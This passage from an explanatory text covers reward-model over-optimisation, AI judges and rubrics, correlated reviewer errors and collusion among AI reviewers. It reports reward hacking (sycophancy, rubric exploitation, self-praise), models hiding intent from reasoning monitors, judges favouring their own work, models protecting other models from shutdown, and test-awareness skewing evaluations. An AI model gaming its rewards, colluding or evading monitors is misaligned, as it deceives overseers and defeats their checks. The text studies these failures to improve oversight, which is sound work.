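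Even with regularly updated reward models, the summarisers learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some labellers seem to have used it as a quick test of accuracy. They preferred the copied summaries to ones people wrote. Ziegler and colleagues warned that testing a model with the same labellers who supplied its training data is "perilous", because a good result may mean only that the model has learned the labellers' habits.

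### How far optimisation can go

To see when a rising score stops meaning better answers, researchers need to know the answers' true quality throughout training. Asking people would be expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in their place. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a small model's score and tracked the gold score.

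They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, an unchanged policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself changes. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true reward follows these curves:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how fast true reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. Both depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, best-of-n gives R = d − 0.1d². The reward model's score rises throughout, but true reward peaks at d = 5, where the gain is 2.5. At d = 10 the gain is back to zero, and beyond that the answers are worse than the starting policy's.

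For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each distance corresponds to a value of n, the number of answers sampled. The last column shows results for a weaker reward model with β = 0.25.

| Distance d | KL | Answers to choose from | True gain, β = 0.1 | True gain, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 2.1 | 0.75 |
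| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 2.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 2.5 | −1.25 |
| 10 | 100 | more than 10⁴³ | 0 | −15 |

Best-of-n is safe in practice with the better reward model, because nobody will generate 200 billion answers to one question. Choosing from 22,000 answers with the weaker model is no better than choosing from six.

In reinforcement learning, true reward peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero where log d = α/β, at a value of d 2.7 times as large. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7 and the gain disappears at d = 7.4. Reinforcement learning takes much more KL than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same harm, so a KL limit that works for one method is a poor guide to the other.

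Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and that form still fit when they extended the tests to 60,000. They also found that β falls smoothly as reward models get larger. Training on more comparisons helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller policy's.

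In these experiments, the widely used KL penalty acted like stopping training early. The policy settled closer to its starting point, but it was no better than an unpenalised policy at the same distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, developers who use the penalty still need new human judgments to find out where true reward peaks.

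The shape of the curves also suggests why quality declines. If the reward model's errors were random noise unrelated to quality, optimisation would be less effective but never harmful. With as much noise as signal, for example, half of each gain in score would be real. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes answers beyond the range where the score was reliable. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then produces answers far longer than anyone wants.

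The experiments leave out two further problems. Real labellers can misjudge what they see, as they did with the gripper, but the gold model's labels were correct by definition. The policies were also too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for more capable systems. For instance, training against a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can teach the model to hide its intent.

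Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy directly on human comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these policies improve and then deteriorate as they move away from their starting point. Gao's reinforcement-learning curve fits the results, which used GPT-4 to judge quality, but a simple quadratic in d fits about equally well. Smaller policies were especially prone to exaggerate simple features such as length.

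### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues could not find a neat formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest KL divergence that the developers allow, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

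The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. A large budget helps only if there are enough comparisons to guide the policy, and extra comparisons help only if the policy is allowed to move far enough to benefit from them.

The formula comes from a simplified mathematical model. It has a large stock of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Someone chooses M pairs of answers without knowing their rewards, and a labeller says which answer in each pair is better. The starting policy chooses among relevant answers without any knowledge of their rewards. The trained policy can use all the labels but has to stay within the budget K. Aouad and colleagues prove that its average gain is at most

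σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof derives one limit from the KL budget and another from the data. High rewards are rare under the starting policy, and a policy that concentrates on rare answers has a high KL divergence from it. Giving the best of N answers produces a KL divergence of about log N, and the best of N normal draws lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average. A budget of K therefore allows a gain of about σ√(2K). The formal argument shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t. Setting t = √(2K)/σ minimizes this bound, giving σ√(2K).

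The data limit the possible gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so choosing an uncompared answer gains nothing on average. Even with the exact rewards of all the compared answers, a policy could only choose the best of about 2pM draws, for an average gain of about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

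Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this limit by taking √(2M) answers and comparing every pair, which needs no more than M comparisons. The results rank these answers, and the policy picks the highest-ranked one that is relevant. Since log √M is half of log M, the policy comes within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit when M and K are large. The same growth holds if the labellers make random Bradley–Terry errors, although the gain may be smaller.

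The number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the budget. If we ignore constants and assume that every answer is relevant to every prompt, the two limits meet at log M = K. A budget of K = 10 then needs e¹⁰ comparisons, or about 22,000, and K = 20 needs e²⁰, or about 485 million. The larger budget allows a gain only 41% larger (a factor of √2). At four seconds per comparison, the pace of Christiano's contractors, 22,000 comparisons take about 24 hours of work, and 485 million take about 540,000 hours, or 270 years of full-time work. Comparing long texts is much slower than comparing short clips. These numbers are for training a reward model; the number of checks needed to audit one depends on how rare its mistakes are.

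Aouad and colleagues also tested the formula in an experiment like Gao's. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. For each model, they generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the highest true reward that best-of-n could reach. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

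This is strong evidence that the returns to extra comparisons diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the square root. A curve based on log M explained 99.0% for the same reward model, and it fit slightly better than √log M when the researchers added errors to a third of the labels. With error-free labels, √log M fit better for the larger reward models. Results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the 8,192 answers that imitates reinforcement learning under a KL penalty. They have not yet tested the formula with human labels or a full training run.

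### Fresh labels in each round

The theorem covers comparisons chosen in advance. Developers can also work in rounds, a practice called iterated RLHF. They train the policy, collect comparisons of its new answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve to estimate the benefit of using a new reward model in each round. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, the final gain rises by βd log k. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round covering d = 7.4 gains nothing, but four rounds covering the same distance gain 5.1. The estimate assumes that each new reward model is as reliable around the current policy as the original was around the starting policy, and it cannot hold for an unlimited number of ever-smaller rounds.

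*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tests the method over four rounds, with a larger reward model again supplying the correct labels. After one round, the policy's true reward collapsed once KL passed about 200 and ended below its starting level. After four rounds, with the policy restarted each time, true reward stayed above its starting level even at high KL. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

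The best results came from training each new reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds so far. Using only the latest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, worked less well, though part of the advantage may come from the larger amount of data. It was also safest to restart the policy from its original version in each round. A policy carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a better reward model. A policy that has spent a long time exploiting a faulty score produces less varied answers, which leaves later training less to learn from.

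A developer therefore has to keep both the old labels and the original policy. In every round, the developer also has to pay for new labels or use AI-generated ones and accept the labelling model's errors. The labels in Wolf's experiment were correct by definition, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when every batch of labels has the same bias.

### Ensembles and pessimism

In the mathematical model of Aouad and colleagues, a policy that goes beyond what its data supports gains nothing more but does no damage, because their ideal reward model gives an average score to any answer missing from the comparisons. A trained neural network may instead give an unfamiliar answer a very high score, and optimisation then finds that answer.

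An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately on the same task. They tend to agree on familiar answers and may disagree on unfamiliar ones, so disagreement can serve as a warning. Suppose three reward models score a familiar answer 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and a strange one 3.0, 2.5 and −1.0. The strange answer has the higher average, 1.5 against 1.0, but a pessimistic rule that compares each answer's lowest score chooses the familiar one, 0.9 against −1.0.

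In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of reward models. They averaged the models' scores and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, choosing clips this way worked worse than choosing them at random.

Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds. Averaging their scores did not clearly improve on using the latest reward model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both worked much better, and came close to the results of pooling all the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues recount a theoretical case for caution, a proof by Banghua Zhu and co-authors that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the data covers the relevant answers well enough.

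Neither remedy works when all the reward models make the same mistake. Every member of an ensemble trained on the gripper comparisons would have scored the empty gripper highly, so the lowest score would also have been high. Pessimism also steers the policy away from good but unfamiliar answers, like the pot of gold in inverse reward design.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it four days later. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In one example Lambert gives, a user claimed to be both a god and a prophet, and the model congratulated them on "stepping into something very big". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

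OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after an answer. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

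Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and in a trial with a small group of users. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

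The thumbs ratings were recent, plentiful and human, so neither a fixed reward model nor a shortage of data explains this failure. A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer at the time, and people often like to hear that they are right. The trial with users could not expose the problem, because it relied on the same kind of evidence: ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. Ziegler and colleagues had described this danger in 2019. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

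People at OpenAI signed off on the update, but they gave the measurements more weight than the judgment of the testers, who had noticed something that no metric had captured. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". It added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the evidence is only qualitative.

### The goblins

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reported a stranger and less harmful case. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. The habit grew in later models. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins.

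The cause was a reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problems without those words. OpenAI does not say whether the reward came from human comparisons, but the mechanism is the same. Playful metaphors were a sign of the intended style, and training made the model use them habitually.

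OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. The company thinks the habit spread partly because it used some of the model's outputs as examples in later training. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Removing a faulty reward does not remove the fault if the reward has already influenced the training examples.

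No test score fell sharply enough to reveal the problem. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it had the same habit. OpenAI had to add a written instruction to Codex to stop it from mentioning goblins.

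## AI judges, shared errors and collusion

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers soon tried asking a language model to compare answers instead. This adds a second automated layer to approval, because an AI judge chooses between two answers and a reward model learns to predict the judge's choices. People write the judge's instructions and may test the finished system, but they no longer make the individual judgments.

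### From human labels to AI labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an Anthropic chatbot to avoid harmful answers using about ten written principles, which they called a constitution, instead of human labels of harm. They started with a model that had been trained with RLHF only to be helpful. In one example, it recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi. When asked to criticise and rewrite its answer, it advised against the idea. The researchers repeated this process, drawing a principle at random each time, and trained another model on the final versions.

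In the second stage, this model wrote pairs of answers to harmful requests, and an AI judge picked the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle. People still compared answers for helpfulness. The researchers trained a reward model on both sets of comparisons and used its scores for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbot less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels of harm. Part of this advantage may come from a change in instructions. The earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, so the models trained on their labels often refused to discuss controversial questions. The crowdworkers who compared the finished models were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. People following the new instructions might also have produced better training labels. But revising ten principles is much easier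 than collecting tens of thousands of labels again.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made a more direct comparison at Google. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Their AI labeller read two answers, wrote out its reasoning and gave a probability that each was better. Models often favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers asked twice, with the order reversed, and averaged the results. Human evaluators then judged the trained models:

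| Human verdict | Starting model | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the starting model's | n/a | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful reply preferred to the starting model's | n/a | 64% | 63% |
| Reply judged harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The small differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Even when the labeller was as small as the model in training, people preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time.

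Lee and colleagues also removed the reward model and had the AI judge rate each answer from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time. A reward model becomes less accurate as the answers change during training. Scoring directly with the judge avoids this problem, but the judge is still a fixed proxy unless someone updates it from new human judgments.

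### Rubrics and what models learn from them

Lambert recounts that developers went on to use AI judges to score training tasks that have no checkable answer. The judge often works from a rubric, a weighted list of criteria written for a particular request. A medical rubric might give 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for naming two warning signs and 2 for mentioning follow-up. An answer that meets only the first and last criteria would earn 7 out of 10 points, a reward of 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats automatic checking of a maths answer as a rubric with one criterion. Developers also combine rubrics with automatic checking. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning behind a correct answer.

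*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliable rubric-based rewards are. The researchers trained a small model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong AI grader. A panel of three leading models from different developers then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. The researchers looked at criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit. With the weak grader on medical questions, all three panel models agreed in rejecting 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, they agreed in rejecting between 15% and 21% throughout. The panel members were also AI models, but they agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

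The graders' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They gave full credit for half-met criteria, such as one warning sign where the rubric required two, credited claims that the answer only implied, and accepted statements that were merely on the right topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Using a better grader therefore reduces the number of mistakes, but adding a second grader may not catch the rest, because it may make the same ones.

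A bad rubric can reward worse answers even when the grader applies it perfectly. When a panel of three models judged by the rubric, it preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong medical grader on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little of it penalised errors or padding. The trained model wrote longer, more complete answers that contained more false claims.

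Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two narrows as the model learns the rubric's requirements. With the weak grader, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, around when the panel's scores peaked, although the grader's own scores kept rising.

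Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted weak points in an AI judge to see how a model finds them. The judge scored answers normally but added a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. In six of eight settings, the model learned to produce the feature while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. Learning took longer when the feature was rare in good answers. The model was exploiting the favoured words after 116 training steps on a dataset where they were slightly more common in successful answers, but only after 460 steps on one where they were more common in unsuccessful answers.

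A second AI judge did not always detect that a model had got worse. One model learned to praise its own answers, and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7. But its score on a general benchmark graded by another AI judge rose slightly, from 10.3 to 10.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the second judge also favored self-praise.

Hiding part of a rubric during training can make it harder to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the model can't rely on the same ones being rewarded every time. Removing 30% to 50% worked best. This helps against narrow tricks, but not when the rubric lacks a criterion it needs.

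The models in these experiments could have found the weak points by trial and error. More capable models may also form a picture of their grader and act on what they believe it rewards, which OpenAI calls reward-seeking. Several leading models have reasoned explicitly about their graders during training without being prompted to. A reward-seeking model could guess a judge's preferences before training has rewarded it for satisfying them.

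### When two reviewers miss the same thing

One precaution is to add a second reviewer. Suppose reviewers A and B each miss 10% of bad actions, and an action goes ahead only if both approve it. The table shows the results for 1,000 bad actions if the reviewers' errors are independent, with the results for complete overlap in brackets.

| | B misses | B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 10 (100) | 90 (0) | 100 |
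| A catches | 90 (0) | 810 (900) | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

For example, two AI reviewers, A and B, might each miss 10% of 1,000 bad actions, where an action gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, B misses 10% of the 100 actions that A missed, so 1% of all bad actions get through. If both miss the same actions, 10% get through and the second reviewer adds nothing. Each reviewer's miss rate is the same in both cases, so testing the reviewers separately can't show which case applies. The same arithmetic applies when one of the reviewers is a person.

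For two reviewers with the same miss rate m, the joint miss rate is

m² + φ·m(1 − m),

where φ is the correlation between their errors: 0 if they are independent and 1 if they coincide. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven developers. At that value, reviewers with 10% miss rates would jointly miss about 4.5% of bad actions, more than four times what someone who simply multiplied the rates would expect.

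Kohli's judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. However many judges of this kind someone adds, the total can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous it was right 91% of the time, and its majority vote was no better than the best single judge.

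Differences in item difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall. Many of the sentences are ambiguous, however, and a judge marked "wrong" had only disagreed with most people. The correlation between judges' errors may be different for dangerous commands, so anyone who relies on two reviewers needs to measure it on the actions those reviewers will check.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models and another 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. These percentages do not belong in the two-by-two table because they don't show how often both models are wrong.

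Shared errors matter when an AI judge has no answer key. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, and rejects a correct answer if its own answer is wrong. In one study, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. This is a problem for any plan to have today's model approve the work of a stronger successor.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tests whether judges favour models that make similar mistakes. Its measure of similarity builds on an older formula:

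(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If the observed figure is 91%, their similarity is 0.5, halfway between chance and complete agreement. The researchers' version also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to every answer.

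In one study, nine AI judges marked the answers of 39 models. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but when the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test with an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

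Some training methods generate a group of answers to one prompt and reward those that score above the group's average. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports that one judge's errors cluster within such groups, so it may misjudge a whole group in the same way. A majority vote among several judges does not address this. The study could not fully separate this clustering from the effect of some prompts being harder than others.

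### Judges of their own work

An AI judge and the model it reviews are most closely related when they are the same model. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had three models compare summaries of news articles, and all three tended to prefer their own to those by people or other models. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the preference grew in proportion, which suggests that recognition contributes to it.

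A good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using maths, factual and coding questions with known answers. On maths problems where only one of two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time. More capable models made fewer mistakes but were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this tendency.

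A judge model that prefers its own wrong answers may not be showing favouritism, because a model that got a question wrong is likely to be a poor judge of other answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and comparing the verdicts. When they repeated the methods of four earlier studies with this control, about half the results lost statistical significance. On a reading test, Llama-3.1-8B favoured its own wrong answers less than it favoured other models' wrong answers. Some self-preference remained. On open-ended requests, Gemma-2-9B favoured its own inferior answers 23 percentage points more than comparable answers from other models.

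When an agent reviews its own actions, where an action appears in the conversation may matter more than writing style. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate the same action both in a new conversation, as something the user had supplied, and among the model's own earlier output. Models often rated the action as safer or more correct when it appeared among their own output. In one test, this placement made a model five times as likely to approve code written under the influence of a planted malicious instruction. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

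The leniency was greatest for bad work that the model had just produced. When the model rated code in a new conversation, working code had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than faulty code. That chance fell to 89% when the model wrote and rated the code in a single response. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. The bias was much weaker for actions by other models or people, so a developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on a fixed set of examples may greatly overestimate how well it will catch its own mistakes.

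### A reviewer with the wrong error rate

A reviewer can also fail because of what its owner tells it. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested this in October 2026 with an AI reviewer of short financial briefs. Each brief contained nine figures about three companies, and the reviewer could look up the source of any figure. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes lost and a missed error as 10 hours lost. Checking all nine figures would therefore take 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error, since 4.5% of 10 hours is 27 minutes.

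The experimenter planted an error in 12 of 40 briefs (30%). The reviewer checked thoroughly when its instructions gave the true error rate, and no errors got through. When the instructions gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief, made none for 29 of the 40 briefs, and missed 9 of the 12 errors. Lower effort explained the whole difference, because the reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a figure that exposed it.

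At a true rate of 3%, skipping the check would have been sensible because the expected loss was 18 minutes and a full check took 27 minutes. At the actual rate of 30%, the expected loss was 180 minutes. In another version of the test, the reviewer also had instructions to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified. It often noted that the 3% figure was unverified but still checked nothing, and errors remained in 17.5% of briefs.

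The experiment used one reviewer model, one kind of document and explicit costs, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems. But the mechanism is another way that reviewers can come to make the same errors. If an organisation gives two reviewers from different developers the same outdated error rate, both may skip the same checks. An agent's good record can also become misleading after the agent is updated or its work changes. Owners can guard against this by basing the stated rate on recent spot checks, or by requiring some lookups whatever the rate.

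### The price of an honest supervisor

Collusion, unlike correlated errors, involves a gain or a shared aim. Economists have a standard way of analysing collusion for gain. Jean Tirole's 1986 paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* describes an owner, a worker and a supervisor who watches the worker on the owner's behalf. The worker knows how easy the job is, and the supervisor sometimes finds proof of this, which the supervisor can hide but cannot fabricate.

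Suppose the worker can do a job for 60 but will be paid 100 if the owner believes it is difficult. The worker gains 40 if the supervisor hides the proof, and would share up to 40 to secure the supervisor's silence. To prevent this deal, the owner must ensure that

supervisor's pay for reporting − supervisor's pay for silence ≥ the most the worker would pay for silence.

In this example, the supervisor needs a reward of at least 40 for reporting, which is as much as the report saves. The owner might recover some of that by lowering the supervisor's basic wage, but a supervisor who dislikes uncertain income will want compensation. Reducing what the worker stands to gain, or making secret payments harder, can be cheaper. Tirole's later work with Jean-Jacques Laffont includes the cost of hiding a payment. If a hidden payment of 40 is worth only 25 to the supervisor, a reward of 25 is enough.

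Training rewards can give AI models the same incentives as money. Suppose a developer gives an agent and its reviewer one point each whenever the agent finishes a task. If blocking a bad action keeps the agent from finishing, the reviewer loses a point by doing its job. It would need at least one point for a justified block to make up for that. The developer can avoid much of this problem by not rewarding the reviewer for finished tasks.

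Unlike Tirole's supervisor, an AI reviewer can invent objections. Rewarding it for every block would encourage false alarms, so someone has to check whether the blocked actions were bad. Checking approved actions also helps, because a reviewer that risks a penalty for hiding a fault needs a smaller reward for reporting it.

Tirole's condition also assumes that the owner can estimate what the worker can offer. A developer controls training rewards, but two models might share an aim that the developer did not intend and does not know about. The developer then cannot be sure that any reward would outweigh that aim.

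### Would different AIs collude?

K. Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and the essay *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022) that developers can avoid collusion even among very capable AI systems. He proposes having some systems suggest plans and others look for faults in them. To deceive people, the systems would all have to keep the same secret, and a single honest report could expose it.

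Developers can make that secrecy harder to maintain by using many systems with different training, knowledge and goals, and by limiting how those systems communicate. They can also clear each system's memory between tasks, so that one system cannot repay another's favour later, and reward a system for exposing a fault. Drexler argues that collusion depends on conditions that designers control.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, took the opposite view in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, arguing that sufficiently intelligent systems could reason about one another's code and reach agreements that people could not join or police. The systems might then behave like a single agent, even if their designers had set them against each other. If that is right, restricting messages between them may not be enough, because each system could work out what the others would do.

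Another objection is that AI systems may not be as diverse as Drexler's proposal requires. Developers train their models on similar data by similar methods, and the evidence on correlated errors suggests that models from different developers can make much the same judgments. But shared mistakes are weak evidence of shared aims, since two models may misread the same sentence without having any reason to protect each other. Drexler's critics also have to explain why every system would expect to do better by keeping the collusion secret than by revealing it.

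Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree partly about how capable the systems are. Yudkowsky's argument assumes systems that can predict one another very accurately, while Drexler's assumes designers who actually maintain the separation. Drexler's condition is the more immediate concern for present-day AI reviewers, because using one model as both agent and reviewer, with the same company training both roles, is convenient but gives up several of the protections he relies on.

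Experiments published in 2026 suggest that collusion is already a concern. Researchers gave models tasks in which honest work would lead to another model being shut down or replaced, and some models acted to protect the other one without being asked. The situations were staged, and the models may have been imitating familiar stories about machines that help one another, but an owner who relied on their reports would still have been misled. A simple precaution is to avoid telling a reviewer what its verdict will mean for the model under review.

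Seeded errors can directly test for collusion. A reviewer that approves known errors when they seem to come from a fellow model, but catches them when they seem to come from a person, may be colluding. The test works only if the reviewer can't distinguish planted errors from real ones, because a reviewer that recognises the test could pass it and still approve real errors. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, warn that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

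### What separation can fix

Switching to another developer's model prevents a reviewer from favouring its own work, but it may do little about shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that sharing a developer raised models' agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points on one dataset and 7 on the other, after adjusting for accuracy and, on the second dataset, architecture. Even models from different developers agreed on wrong answers far more often than chance would predict.

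Real differences in knowledge are more useful. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tested 12 pairs of models, using the weaker model in each pair to label training data for the stronger one. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. An owner choosing a second reviewer should therefore compare where the candidates fail, and may do better with a slightly less accurate model whose errors differ from the first reviewer's.

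A different source of evidence can help more than another opinion. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) mentions a system that runs a logic-solving program when five language models split three to two. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be to run the program's tests or check who else uses a branch before deleting it. Consulting the extra source only when the reviewers disagree saves money, but it misses the mistakes they all make. In Kohli's experiment, all nine judges gave the same wrong answer on 29 of the 1,000 items.

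Starting the reviewer in a new conversation, without the agent's earlier output, addresses the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found, but it doesn't give the reviewer any new knowledge. A fresh copy of the same model may still interpret "old branches" as the agent did, and if the new conversation leaves out too much, the reviewer may not see the user's one clear instruction.

Separate incentives remove a reason to approve bad work, but they can't make up for poor information. Lijo's reviewer had no stake in the briefs and faced a large penalty for every missed error, yet it let three-quarters of the faulty briefs through. It needed an accurate error rate, which its owner could have obtained by having people check a random sample of the briefs.

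## Permission requests in Claude Code and Codex

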